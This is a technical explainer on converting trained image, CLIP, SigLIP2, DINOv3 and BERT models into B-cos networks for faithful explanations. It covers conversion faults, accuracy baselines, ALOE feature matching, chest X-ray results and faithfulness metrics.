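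Fine-tuning does not always need the full 90 epochs. The converted ResNet-18 took 29 epochs to match the accuracy of the B-cos network trained from scratch.

Stability problems seen when training from scratch may also matter for fine-tuning. The largest B-cos vision transformers diverged at the start of training, and Böhle and colleagues fixed this by extending the warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from a low value, to 50,000 steps instead of 10,000. They also found that gradients in B-cos networks tend to be much smaller than in ordinary ones, so a clipping threshold (a cap on the size of gradients) copied from an ordinary recipe may not suit them. They switched to adaptive clipping, which sets the cap relative to the size of the weights.

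### Faults and their symptoms

A conversion can go wrong without an error message. Arya and colleagues undid parts of their recipe one at a time on ResNet-18, starting from a version with 71.5% accuracy and a GridPG score of 86.8%. Each result below comes from a single run, but the gaps are far larger than the half-point variation they saw between repeated runs.

| Fault | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation still subtracts its stored mean | GridPG falls from 86.8% to 28.8% |
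| The network averages over positions before classifying | GridPG falls to 63.8%, accuracy stays at 71.5% |
| The ReLUs are missing | Accuracy falls to 63.4%, GridPG stays close at 86.0% |

The first fault leaves a bias in the network, because the stored mean is a constant. Suppose a unit outputs 6 for an image, with a stored mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.63. Normalisation reduces this to 1.22. W(x) includes the division by 1.63 but not the subtraction of the mean, so the unit's attributions add up to 6/1.63 = 3.67, three times the normalised output. The excess of 2.45 is the omitted constant, 4/1.63.

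Deleting every parameter labelled "bias" doesn't remove this constant, because software usually stores the mean separately. Layer normalisation avoids the problem because it computes its mean from the current image. Subtracting that mean is a linear operation on the input, so W(x) can include it, and a converter only has to delete the constant that layer normalisation adds at the end.

Averaging before classifying is harder to catch, because the attributions still add up to the output and accuracy doesn't fall. It changes how the evidence is divided among positions. Suppose the class weight is (1, 0), a position on the dog has features (5, 0), and a position in the background has features (1, 5). The weighted sums are 5 and 1. If the network classifies each position first, with B = 2, it multiplies each sum by that position's own cosine. The cosine is 1 for the dog and about 0.2 for the background,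 so the contributions are 5 and about 0.2, and the background gets about 4% of the total.

If the network averages first, it computes a single cosine, 0.77, between the class weight and the averaged features (3, 2.5). This scales both contributions equally, so the background keeps its full 1/6 share (17%). The last layer therefore can't suppress the contribution of a badly aligned position, and some attribution goes to the wrong tiles. At B = 1 the two orders give the same result, so checking for identical outputs after rewriting won't reveal the mistake.

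Removing the ReLUs hurts accuracy because the weights were trained with them. In the original network, a unit whose weighted sum is −3 outputs zero. In the converted network without ReLUs, a cosine of −0.3 turns the −3 into −0.9, so the next layer receives a negative input from a unit that previously output only zero or positive values. The B-cos ResNet-18 that Böhle and colleagues trained from scratch also has no ReLUs, but it reached 68.5%, about five points more than the converted version without them. The loss therefore comes from the mismatch with the old weights, which 90 epochs at a low learning rate did not fix.

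Since one of these faults shows up only in accuracy and another only in GridPG, a converter needs to measure both.

Other faults are visible in the explanations themselves. For example, Böhle and colleagues found that some B-cos networks trained from scratch drew evidence for every class from the edges of the image. To diagnose this fault, they subtracted the average explanation over all classes from the explanation for one class. If the result shows the object clearly, the network has the fault.

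Their cure, training the wrong classes towards a score of zero, takes two adjustments. Binary cross-entropy turns each class score into a probability, and a score of zero normally means 0.5. Böhle and colleagues therefore add a constant to every score inside the loss:

log(1/(C − 1))

Here C is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes the constant is about −6.9, so a score of zero now means a probability of 0.001. The target for wrong classes is also 1/C, or 0.001, so a wrong class reaches its target exactly when its score is zero. The constant is the same for every class and is part of the loss, so the attributions still add up to the network's class scores.

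Explanations can also show a regular grid pattern laid over the object. Böhle and colleagues saw this in their ResNets and attributed it to the layers that shrink the feature maps. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) traces such patterns to strided convolutions, which move their filter several pixels at a time. When the steps are too large to capture fine detail in the input, that detail reappears as a false pattern, which is called aliasing. The paper replaces the strided convolutions with BlurPool or ASAP layers, which smooth away the fine detail before shrinking the map.

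On a pneumonia dataset, the corrected B-cos networks were about 2% less accurate than the ordinary baseline, but they detected about 80% of pneumonia cases, compared with the baseline's 45%, and had an AUROC of 88%, compared with 82%. These figures compare whole networks, so they don't isolate the effect of the new layers on classification. The effect on vision transformers is still unknown.

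## How much accuracy converted image classifiers keep

Arya and colleagues converted twelve trained ImageNet classifiers, including ResNets, a DenseNet and vision transformers of several sizes. Whether conversion cost accuracy depends on the baseline. The obvious one is the checkpoint, the saved weights that the conversion started from, but two others answer different questions:

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Accuracy of the twelve converted networks |
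|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | What a user loses by switching to the converted network | Higher on 5 of 12, average difference close to zero |
| B-cos network trained from scratch | What reusing trained weights adds | 2.5 points higher on average |
| Original network after 90 more epochs of ordinary training | What the B-cos changes themselves cost | Higher on 2 of 12, up to 2.8 points lower on small transformers |

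Comparing the converted model with the checkpoint mixes the effect of the B-cos changes with that of the extra training. The third baseline separates the two, and it is the right comparison for anyone who could fine-tune the original model instead. The first baseline is the right one for someone who would otherwise keep using the checkpoint as it is, and by that measure conversion loses almost no accuracy on average.

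Converted networks were on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, partly because they had more training in total, with 90 epochs on top of the original run. The small transformers probably also account for much of this average gain. Small B-cos transformers trained from scratch fall much further short of their ordinary counterparts than large ones do, so conversion had more room to improve on them.

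### Why ResNet-50 lost 3.6 points

Comparing a converted network with its original checkpoint can overstate the accuracy lost to conversion. The second of ResNet-50's two sets of trained weights, which was trained for longer, was 80.9% accurate before conversion and 77.3% after, a loss of 3.6 points. But when Arya and colleagues retrained the unconverted network in the same way, its accuracy also fell, to 77.7%. The fine-tuning recipe therefore accounts for 3.2 of the 3.6 points, and the remaining 0.4 is no larger than the variation they saw between repeated runs of ResNet-18.

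The longer original training presumably produced weights that 90 epochs of a plainer recipe can't preserve. The first set of weights came from a standard recipe and had little to lose in this way, and conversion raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 76.6%. Conversion narrowed the gap between the two sets from 4.8 points to 0.7, so choosing the more accurate checkpoint brought little benefit. Fine-tuning with the original network's training recipe, if it is known, might keep more of the advantage.

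This network's loss of 3.6 points also lowers the average for all twelve. Without it, the average difference from the checkpoint would be about 0.3 points higher.

### Which starting weights work best

Arya and colleagues also converted ResNet-50 models pretrained with CLIP, which trains a network to match images with their captions, and with DINO, which trains on images without labels.

| Starting weights for ResNet-50 | Accuracy after conversion (%) |
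|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 |
| CLIP | 75.3 |
| ImageNet labels, first set | 76.6 |
| DINO | 77.0 |
| ImageNet labels, second set | 77.3 |

Every trained starting point beat random weights, by 2.6 to 4.6 points. The differences among the best three are small. DINO's result matters mainly because it means a network can be a good starting point without being trained on any labels.

The random row understates the accuracy a B-cos ResNet-50 can reach from scratch, because that network was trained at the low learning rate that suits trained weights. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, a B-cos ResNet-50 trained from random weights for 90 epochs at the same low rate reached 72.2%, close to the 72.7% above. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 70.4% under the same settings, nearly six points below the standard checkpoint's 76.1%. Böhle and colleagues trained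 convolutional B-cos networks at a higher rate, and these came closer to the published accuracy of ordinary networks.

### Scaling the weights in transformers

All of these conversions left the weight vectors at their trained lengths, which is hardest to justify in vision transformers. When Arya and colleagues scaled the vectors to length 1, the larger transformers gained up to 2 percentage points. ViTc-S, a small vision transformer whose first layers are convolutions, reached 78.0% with scaled weights and 76.0% without. A 2-point gain matters because the largest deficit against an equally retrained original was 2.8 points.

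The networks with scaled weights converged more slowly, as expected, because scaling changes the network's output before fine-tuning begins and the first epochs go into recovering from that change. Scaled weights are worth trying on a larger transformer that will train for a full 90 epochs, but unscaled weights may do better if training stops early. Scaling also changes how strongly training pushes the weights towards the input, so anyone choosing between the two versions should run GridPG on both as well as comparing their accuracy.

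### How much training conversion saves

Arya and colleagues counted the epochs a converted network needed to match the final accuracy of a B-cos network trained from scratch. The converted ResNet-18 needed 29 epochs, which made conversion about three times faster than training from scratch. Two of the large models showed no speedup.

The measured speedup depends on how good the network trained from scratch is. A converted network quickly overtakes a weak one, such as the small B-cos transformers, so the speedup looks large. The largest B-cos transformers came close to their ordinary counterparts, which made them harder to match and probably explains at least part of the missing speedup. The count also leaves out the training of the original network. That is reasonable if someone else has already trained and published it, but a team that has to train it first would save nothing.

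### Copying the original network's features

The weakness seen with ResNet-50 becomes more serious with newer, stronger networks. In *Align Once to Explain*, Maser, Gairola and colleagues (2026) converted vision transformers trained on very large image collections. They compared the earlier conversion method, B-cosification, with a new one called ALOE, which trains the B-cos network to reproduce the original network's features rather than to predict labels.

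ALOE freezes the original network and uses it as the teacher. Both networks receive the same image, and training adjusts the B-cos network until its features resemble the teacher's, which requires no labels. The choice of loss function for measuring this resemblance mattered little. For one of the teachers, four loss functions gave between 83.5% and 84.0% accuracy.

Maser and colleagues compared the networks using linear probes. They froze each network, trained a single linear layer on its features and measured that layer's accuracy on ImageNet and nine other datasets. All three networks below use the ViT-B/16 architecture. One was trained on labelled images, SigLIP2 on images with captions, and DINOv3 on images alone.

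| Original network | Test | Original (%) | Earlier conversion (%) | ALOE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | ImageNet | 81.2 | 77.7 | 81.1 |
| | Average of ten datasets | 79.6 | 74.6 | 80.4 |
| SigLIP2 | ImageNet | 84.2 | 75.1 | 83.8 |
| | Average of ten datasets | 89.7 | 80.0 | 89.2 |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet | 84.4 | 73.6 | 84.0 |
| | Average of ten datasets | 90.2 | 70.7 | 90.0 |

The earlier method lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.5 points for the network trained on labels and by about 11 for DINOv3, so Arya and colleagues' average loss of about zero doesn't carry over to stronger networks. Accuracy fell most on tasks that require fine distinctions. On a dataset of car models, the earlier conversion reduced the accuracy of a probe on DINOv3's features from 94.5% to 50.9%, a much larger drop than on ImageNet.

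ALOE kept nearly all of the original accuracy on these tests. On ImageNet it lost between 0.04 and 0.4 points for the three networks in the table, and the ten-dataset average rose slightly for the one trained with labels. A larger DINOv3 model lost 0.3 points on both measures. The original checkpoint is a fair baseline here, unlike with the earlier method, because the B-cos network learns only to imitate the original. Giving the original the same extra training would mean training it to imitate itself.

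Tasks that need detail at every pixel lost more accuracy. Maser and colleagues trained a linear layer on DINOv3's features to estimate the distance to each point in an indoor photograph, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The original got 87.1% of pixels right, the ALOE version 78.5% and the earlier conversion 65.0%. Under a looser measure that compares only relative distances, the scores were 96.7%, 94.2% and 83.1%. A converted network can therefore keep its classification accuracy but lose information that another application needs.

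ALOE needs few images. For DINOv3, accuracy on ImageNet stayed between 82.6% and 83.0% whether the team used 15,000 images or 15 million, and a longer run raised it to 84.0%. *Align Once to Explain* reports that ALOE needs 100 to 1,000 times less data than training from scratch. Using fewer images doesn't necessarily reduce computation, because training can pass over each image many times.

### Converted networks on chest X-rays

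The ImageNet results come from the task that the original networks were trained for. In practice, people often fine-tune an ImageNet network on their own data, and the chest X-ray study tests conversion in that setting. The study is only partly independent, since Arya and Schiele co-wrote it. The original and converted networks started from the same ImageNet weights and both trained for 30 epochs on the X-rays, so neither had the advantage of extra training. Each result is an average over 15 runs, with three random seeds on each of five data splits.

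On the pneumonia dataset, the converted ResNet-50 was 80.5% accurate and the ordinary one 83.5%. The converted network found 74.8% of the pneumonia cases and the ordinary one 50.6%. Those percentages are easier to weigh as counts. The reported scores imply that about 225 of every 1,000 images show pneumonia:

| Per 1,000 images | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Converted ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia cases found | 114 | 168 |
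| Pneumonia cases missed | 111 | 57 |
| Healthy images flagged as pneumonia | 54 | 138 |

The converted network makes more mistakes overall than the original but misses about half as many pneumonia cases. Which network is better depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right 77.5% of the time.

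Conversion does not always increase the number of cases found. The study trained the ResNet-50 under six settings, combining three levels of data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as shifts, rotations and blur) with two ways of sampling the images. One of these, oversampling, shows the rarer class more often, so that the network sees pneumonia and healthy lungs equally often.

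| Augmentation | Oversampling | Accuracy, ordinary / converted (%) | Pneumonia cases found, ordinary / converted (%) | AUROC, ordinary / converted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 83.4 / 83.0 | 56.4 / 54.1 | 83.7 / 83.5 |
| None | Yes | 83.3 / 82.8 | 49.7 / 53.8 | 83.0 / 83.4 |
| Light | No | 83.4 / 82.2 | 55.6 / 55.9 | 83.3 / 84.3 |
| Light | Yes | 83.3 / 81.8 | 49.9 / 61.8 | 83.1 / 84.6 |
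| Heavy | No | 83.4 / 84.1 | 56.1 / 55.6 | 83.5 / 87.7 |
| Heavy | Yes | 83.5 / 80.5 | 50.6 / 74.8 | 83.3 / 86.7 |

The figures of 74.8% and 50.6% come from the last row. With heavy augmentation but no oversampling, the converted network detected about as many cases as the ordinary one and was slightly more accurate. Oversampling made the converted network predict "pneumonia" much more often, which increased both the number of cases it detected and the number of false alarms.

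AUROC is a better measure of what the network has learned, because it doesn't depend on where the cut-off lies. On this measure, the converted network gained nothing without augmentation, about a point with light augmentation and three to four points with heavy augmentation. Augmentation hardly changed the ordinary network's score. A training recipe tuned for the ordinary ResNet-50 might have narrowed the gap, since the study's settings list the same loss for both kinds of network, and that loss was designed for B-cos networks.

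The second dataset has labels for 14 findings, several of which can appear in one image. The study reports mean average precision (mAP), which is highest when a network ranks the true cases of each finding at the top. With light augmentation and no oversampling, the converted ResNet-50 scored 53.5% and the ordinary one 50.6%. Across all six settings, the converted network scored 1.0 to 2.9 points higher when training used augmentation, and 3.4 and 4.4 points lower in the two settings without it.

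DenseNet-121 did worse. Its converted version had a much higher AUROC than the ordinary one (92.6% against 85.0%), but a lower mAP (49.0% against 52.1%), and it detected only 27.4% of the findings, against 39.8%. AUROC can be higher while mAP is lower when a finding is rare. Ranking a few healthy images above the true cases barely changes AUROC, because there are so many healthy images, but it considerably lowers precision at the top of the list.

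The smoothing layers that remove the grid pattern from explanations can also lower accuracy. On the 14 findings, they cut the converted ResNet-50's mAP from 53.5% to 47.8% with BlurPool and 47.6% with ASAP, below the ordinary network's 50.6%. On the pneumonia dataset, they lowered accuracy by about a point or less in the study's main setting, and not at all with heavy augmentation and no oversampling. When the networks were trained on ImageNet from random weights, the two layers lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 1.5 points, though each figure comes from a single run. The loss on the 14 findings may be larger because the weights were trained with the strided convolutions that the new layers replace.

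## Converting CLIP, an image encoder matched to text

Unlike the classifiers converted so far, CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. Its two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, each turn their input into a vector called an embedding. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images with captions. Training pulled each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

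CLIP can therefore classify images into classes that nobody trained it to recognise. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and embeds the captions with the text encoder. The predicted class is the one whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. If the image scores 0.27 with the dog caption and 0.21 with the cat caption, the prediction is "dog". This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples of the classes.

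Arya and colleagues used CLIP's weights as one starting point for an ImageNet classifier, but fine-tuning on class labels loses the link to text. In a separate experiment, they converted CLIP's image encoder, a ResNet-50, and tried to keep it matched to text.

### Training against the original's embeddings

They converted the image encoder with the same steps as the classifiers, then trained it to reproduce the embedding that a frozen copy of the original gives each image. This training needs neither class labels nor captions. The text encoder stays unchanged, because its embeddings still fit if the converted encoder places images where the original did.

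The training loss comes from SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP that treats every image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question. Here the original's image embeddings take the place of the captions. For the converted embedding s of image i and the original embedding t of image j, the loss is

−log σ(z × (a × cos(sᵢ, tⱼ) + c))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and z is 1 if i and j are the same image and −1 if they are not. The numbers a and c set the scale. With a = 10 and c = −5, a converted embedding with a cosine of 0.9 to the original embedding of the same image adds about 0.02 to the loss. A cosine of 0.3 to the original embedding of a different image adds about 0.13. Training lowers the total by moving each converted embedding towards its own target and away from the others.

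The loss can penalize even a perfect copy. Two photographs of the same breed of dog may have original embeddings with a cosine of 0.8, which a perfect copy would reproduce. With the numbers above, the loss for this pair is about 3.05, so training pushes the copy away from the original's arrangement of embeddings. In *Align Once to Explain*, Maser and colleagues avoid this by using 1 − cos(s, t) on matching pairs only. The problem seems small in practice, since their results hardly depended on the choice of loss.

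Arya and colleagues trained on either ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images, or CC3M, with about 3 million images from the web. These are about 0.3% and 0.8% of the number OpenAI used to train CLIP. Each training step runs the frozen original encoder forwards and the converted encoder forwards and backwards, so it takes somewhat more computation than an ordinary step on the same images. Conversion still takes less computation overall because it uses far fewer images and does not train the text encoder.

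### Zero-shot accuracy by kind of data

The original CLIP encoder classified 60% of ImageNet images correctly without any labelled examples. The version converted on ImageNet images scored 59%, and the version converted on CC3M scored 52%. The 59% overstates how well the method works, because the conversion used the same kind of images as the test, though not their labels. The 52% is a better guide to accuracy when the test images differ from the conversion images.

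Accuracy fell more on more specialised tests. It dropped from 54% to 37% on photographs of cars, where the classes are individual car models, and from 30% to 11% on digits cropped from street numbers, where random guessing would give about 10%.

Linear probe accuracy stayed much closer to the original model's. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can find any direction in the features that separates the classes, whereas zero-shot classification has to use the directions the text encoder supplies.

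A two-dimensional example with two classes shows how zero-shot and probe results can differ. Let the captions for car models A and B have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The original encoder places a photograph of A at (0.8, 0.6) and one of B at (0.6, 0.8), so both match the right caption. Suppose conversion shifts the photographs' embeddings slightly, to (0.95, 0.31) and (0.8, 0.6). Both photographs now match caption A, but their embeddings still differ, so a probe trained on labelled examples can separate them. A gap between zero-shot and probe results therefore suggests that the converted encoder's embeddings still capture much of the difference between car models but are no longer aligned with the text encoder's embeddings.

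The converted encoder probably drifted because the conversion images did not cover everything the original could do. ImageNet has classes for types of car, such as sports cars, but hardly any for particular models, and none for house numbers. The training loss compares the two encoders only on images in the training set, so nothing keeps the converted encoder close to the original on other images. This explanation is inferred from the pattern of drops in the scores. A direct test would add unlabelled pictures of cars and house numbers to the conversion set and measure whether the scores recover.

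Later results suggest that the training objective matters too. When Maser and colleagues converted SigLIP2's image encoder, they varied how much of the original the converted version had to imitate. They measured the average accuracy of linear probes on ten datasets:

| What the converted encoder had to match | Average probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final embedding only | 75.5 |
| Also the features of the last block | 77.9 |
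| Also those two thirds of the way through | 85.2 |
| Also those one third of the way through | 85.4 |
| All blocks | 84.9 |

Matching only the final embedding, as in the CLIP conversion, scored almost ten points lower than also matching intermediate layers. In another comparison, the new encoder was trained on 1.5 million images, about as many as the earlier method used, and still scored about eight points higher on ImageNet. Training on only 15,000 images lowered its score by less than one point. So part of the CLIP conversion's loss that seems to come from poor data coverage may instead come from not matching intermediate layers. These are probe results on a vision transformer, though, and they don't show why a converted ResNet-50 lost its zero-shot ability on digits.

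### Mapping a B-cos network into CLIP's space

Another way to combine readable explanations with text is to leave CLIP's image encoder alone and connect a different network to the text encoder. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, do this with one linear layer. They pass the ImageNet training images through a frozen vision network and through CLIP, and fit a matrix W and a constant vector b so that

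Wᵀf(x) + b ≈ CLIP(x)

where f(x) is the network's feature vector for image x. The fit is ordinary least squares. For a network with 2,048 features and a CLIP model with 512-dimensional embeddings, it involves about a million numbers, far fewer than the 25 million or so in a ResNet-50. Arya and colleagues used this method, Text2Concept, as the comparison for converted CLIP, with a B-cos network supplying the features.

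The mapping works surprisingly well when the network has learned relevant features in its own training. Moayeri and colleagues found that vision transformers trained on ImageNet without labels could sort images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. Most of their networks were also better than CLIP itself at naming colours, but most barely beat chance at recognising digits. A linear layer can only recombine the features it receives, and training only on ImageNet puts little pressure on a network to learn what distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

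Text2Concept and conversion can therefore both end up weak on digits, but for different reasons. The mapped network never had CLIP's ability to recognize digits, while the converted encoder starts with some of that ability and loses it. Better training could in principle preserve it in the converted encoder.

If the purpose is explanation, the constant b has to go, because it is a bias term and W(x)x would leave it out.

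### From a similarity score to pixels

The converted encoder computes its embedding as W(x)x, so any caption can have its own pixel map. If t is the caption's embedding scaled to length 1, the similarity before the final rescaling is

tᵀW(x)x

The row vector tᵀW(x) replaces a classifier's weights for one class and gives attributions in the same way. The final rescaling divides by the image embedding's length, which is the same for every caption.

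For example, let two halves of an image contribute (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.6) to the embedding. For a caption with the embedding (1, 0), the halves score 0.5 and 0.1. For a caption with the embedding (0.6, 0.8), they score 0.38 and 0.54. Changing the caption changes which half scores higher, without any retraining. The text encoder is still an ordinary network, however, so the map explains how the image matched the caption's embedding but not how the text encoder produced that embedding.

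In CLIP's ResNet-50 these maps are blurry because of the last layer, which uses attention pooling instead of a simple average over positions. The average of all positions acts as a query, each position gets an attention weight according to how well it matches the query, and the embedding is the weighted sum of one value vector per position. The weights depend on the whole scene and not on the caption, so a patch of grass gets the same weight whether the caption mentions a dog or a lawn. Small positive matches in many background positions then add up.

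Arya and colleagues get a sharper map by weighting each value vector by cosᵖ, its cosine with the caption's embedding, raised to the power p. This resembles the B-cos transformation, with the caption in the role of the weights. For example, suppose an object covers 9 positions of a 7 × 7 feature map and the background covers the other 40. Suppose also that all value vectors have length 1, and that their cosine with the caption is 0.30 at the object's positions and 0.10 at the background's. The middle column below shows the object's share of the total.

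| Exponent p | Object's share (%) | Object's share if the cosines are swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 7 |
| 1 | 67 | 2 |
| 2 | 86 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 98 | 0.1 |

Raising p also changes the score that the map explains, and CLIP doesn't use the new score to make its prediction. Suppose an image has two positions with equal attention. Their cosines with "dog" are 0.6 and 0, and their cosines with "garden" are both 0.35. CLIP adds them up and chooses "garden", by 0.7 to 0.6. With p = 2, the score for "dog" is 0.6³ ≈ 0.22 and the score for "garden" is 2 × 0.35³ ≈ 0.09, so "dog" wins. The sharpened map shows clear evidence for a dog in an image that CLIP labels as a garden. The map's values add up exactly to the new score, but that score doesn't explain CLIP's prediction. Anyone who uses p above 0 should at least check that the weighted score and the original similarity pick the same caption.

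A better localisation score obtained by raising p doesn't show that the encoder became more interpretable either, because the encoder hasn't changed.

The last column of the table covers a further risk, that the background may match the text better than the object does. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) compares the patch tokens of several vision transformers (the vectors they compute for each image patch) with text embeddings. In two CLIP models and the similar MetaCLIP, patches on the object consistently matched the text less well than patches in the background. A SigLIP model trained for the study showed the same pattern. If value vectors in a converted encoder were inverted like this, a higher p would concentrate the map on the background. Arya and colleagues converted a ResNet-50, and a transformer's patch tokens are not the same as its value vectors, so the result is a reason to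 look at the unweighted cosines first but not evidence against their maps. *The Explainability Illusion* suggests that the inversion may be a product of the training task, whereas several earlier studies treated it as a flaw to repair by changing the last attention block.

### Newer encoders

The case for conversion is stronger for newer encoders because people find their features harder to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested how well people could understand the internal features of six vision transformers, using 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Participants predicted where a feature would respond in a new image and described what it represented. DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP were consistently harder to understand than two transformers trained on labels. Interpretability did not correlate with the models' performance on other tasks, which suggests that capable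 models need not be hard to understand, though six models is a small sample for a correlation.

The conversion recipe that served CLIP's ResNet-50 does badly on these encoders. Applied to SigLIP2, it lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 17 points. ALOE, the method of Maser and colleagues, lost less than one:

| SigLIP2 image encoder | Original (%) | Earlier conversion (%) | ALOE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
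| ViT-B/16 | 78.1 | 61.0 | 77.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 82.3 | – | 82.0 |
| ViT-so400m/16 | 82.6 | – | 82.4 |

Maser's model card, *ALOE*, gives an even lower figure, 58.7%, for the earlier conversion and nearly the same one for ALOE. As with CLIP, the text encoder is the original, and users can request a map for any caption they write. Part of the gain comes from matching the original at three depths. ALOE also adds a penalty that keeps the size of each layer's weights close to the original's, because the weights could otherwise grow without limit during long training runs.

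ALOE trains on 3 million images for 40 passes, or about 120 million images counting repeats. That is about 1.2% of one pass through SigLIP2's training set, which has about 10 billion images.

ALOE also better preserves the fine-grained abilities that CLIP lost. On a dataset of aircraft models, probes on SigLIP2's features scored 75.4% before conversion, 45.0% after the earlier conversion and 73.0% after ALOE. So on this dataset the earlier conversion damaged the features themselves, not only their match with the text.

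Self-supervised encoders have no text side to preserve, and their remaining weakness was detail at each position. Maser's later model card, *ALOEv2 (multi-resolution DINOv3)*, attributes much of this weakness to training only at 224 pixels, since tasks such as depth estimation use larger images. Another 30,000 training steps at 224, 384 and 480 pixels brought performance on these tasks close to that of the original DINOv3. The new version also corrects a mistake in the first, which matched the second-to-last block instead of the last. The GridPG score rose from 82.7% to 87.8% for the base model and from 80.7% to 84.4% for the large one, but fell from 79.6% to 75.8% for the small one.

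*DINO-QPM* (2026) instead adapts DINOv2 so that a person can interpret how it classifies images in general, not just how it classifies a single image. It benefits significantly from versions of DINOv2 with register tokens, which are extra vectors that don't correspond to any image patch. Without them, the transformer stores information about the whole image in patches with little detail, such as plain background. ALOE matches DINOv3's register tokens one by one to keep the converted network's computation close to the original's.

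Maser and colleagues also put a converted SigLIP2 encoder inside a language model that answers questions about images, and traced single words of its answers, such as "racket", back to the image. They used AttnLRP, a post-hoc method, to trace through the language model, so only the part of the explanation that covers the image encoder comes from the network's own computation.

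## Converting language models for text classification

A text classifier assigns a text to a class, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Many text classifiers start from BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words. BERT reads the whole text at once and computes a vector for each token. To turn it into a classifier, a user adds a small prediction head, which computes class scores from one of these vectors, and fine-tunes the whole model on labelled examples.

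Arya and colleagues converted image classifiers that could already do their task, but a pre-trained BERT still has to learn its classification task. Wang and colleagues' B-cos LM method converts the model and teaches it the task in one training run. They converted BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT) and RoBERTa (a version of BERT with a better training recipe), and tested them on three datasets: AG News (news stories on four topics), IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) and HateXplain (toxic and non-toxic online posts).

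### Changes to the model

The conversion replaces every linear layer with a B-cos layer that starts from the trained weights, and it removes all bias terms. Wang and colleagues set B to 1.5 for AG News and HateXplain and to 1.25 for IMDB, lower than the value of 2 that worked for image classifiers.

They also remove the activation function in the prediction head, which for BERT is tanh. Including an activation function f in W(x) requires treating it as multiplication by f(z)/z, which can be unstable when z is close to zero. For the sigmoid function, which other prediction heads use, this ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, so a tiny change in the input could flip the explanation. For tanh, the ratio stays close to 1, but computing it still requires dividing one tiny number by another. Without the activation function, the head is still somewhat non-linear because B is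 greater than 1.

The training loss is binary cross-entropy, as for the B-cos image classifiers. Training runs for five epochs in batches of 16 texts, with a learning rate of 0.00002 or 0.00003. On one NVIDIA H100 GPU, training the converted BERT for one epoch takes about 40 minutes on AG News, 10 on IMDB and 5 on HateXplain.

### How a token gets its score

Text enters the model as embeddings, one vector per token. The converted model computes each class score as W(x)x, where x holds the embeddings of all the tokens, so each token has its own weights in W(x). A token's contribution to the class score is the dot product of these weights and its embedding.

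Here is an invented example with embeddings of only two numbers, for the class "positive":

| Token | Embedding | Weights for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 |
| great | (2, 1) | (0.9, 0.4) | 2.2 |
| film | (1, 3) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to the class score of 2.9, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of about 0.95. They don't add up to the probability.

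As with the image classifiers, one backward pass from the class score gives the weights if the program holds the input-dependent factors fixed, including the standard deviation by which layer normalisation divides. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, already fit the scheme because W(x)x + x = (W(x) + I)x, where I is the identity matrix.

In BERT, an embedding is the sum of a vector for the word, a vector for its position and a vector for the text segment it belongs to. Wang and colleagues attribute the class score to this sum, so the total includes the contribution of position, which is left out in vision transformers when the attributions cover only the image. But a word's high score can partly reflect its position in the text.

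### Accuracy

The baseline is the same pre-trained model with ordinary fine-tuning for the same five epochs. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy was 94.06% with ordinary fine-tuning and 91.00% with conversion. The converted model therefore makes about 50% more errors, getting about 90 of every 1,000 reviews wrong compared with about 59 for the ordinary model.

Wang and colleagues report a loss of only about one point on AG News and HateXplain. But in two comparisons in the paper, accuracy on HateXplain falls from 80.77% to 78.64%, a loss of 2.1 points, or about 41 of the 1,924 test posts. A lower B might have reduced the loss, since the converted model reached 79.2% at B = 1.25 and 78.1% at B = 1.5 in a separate set of runs on HateXplain.

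As with BERT, the converted DistilBERT and RoBERTa models came close to the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on most of the tasks. For IMDB and AG News, the researchers used half of the test set for validation and then measured accuracy on the whole test set, so the accuracies reported for these two datasets may be slightly too high for both ordinary and converted models.

### Three scores for explanations of text

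Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness in three ways. Two of the scores rank the tokens by their attributions, mask some of them and record what happens to the probability of the predicted class:

- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop in probability after masking the most important tokens. Higher is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the drop in probability after keeping only the most important tokens. Lower is better.

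Suppose a model gives a post a 0.90 probability of being toxic. Masking the top 10% of tokens lowers this to 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 40 points. Keeping only the top 10% gives 0.84, so sufficiency is 6 points. If keeping only those tokens had raised the probability to 0.95, sufficiency would be −5 points. The researchers repeat the calculation for the top 20%, 30% and so on to 90%, and average the results. A common criticism of such tests is that both scores depend on how the model handles text with missing tokens.

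The third score, the **sequence pointing game** (SeqPG), is the text version of GridPG and needs no masking. The researchers join two texts of different classes, such as a sports story and a technology story, and compute an explanation for each class. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the matching text, averaged over the two classes. If the sports story receives 80% of the positive attribution for "sports" and the technology story receives 70% of the positive attribution for "technology", the score is 75%.

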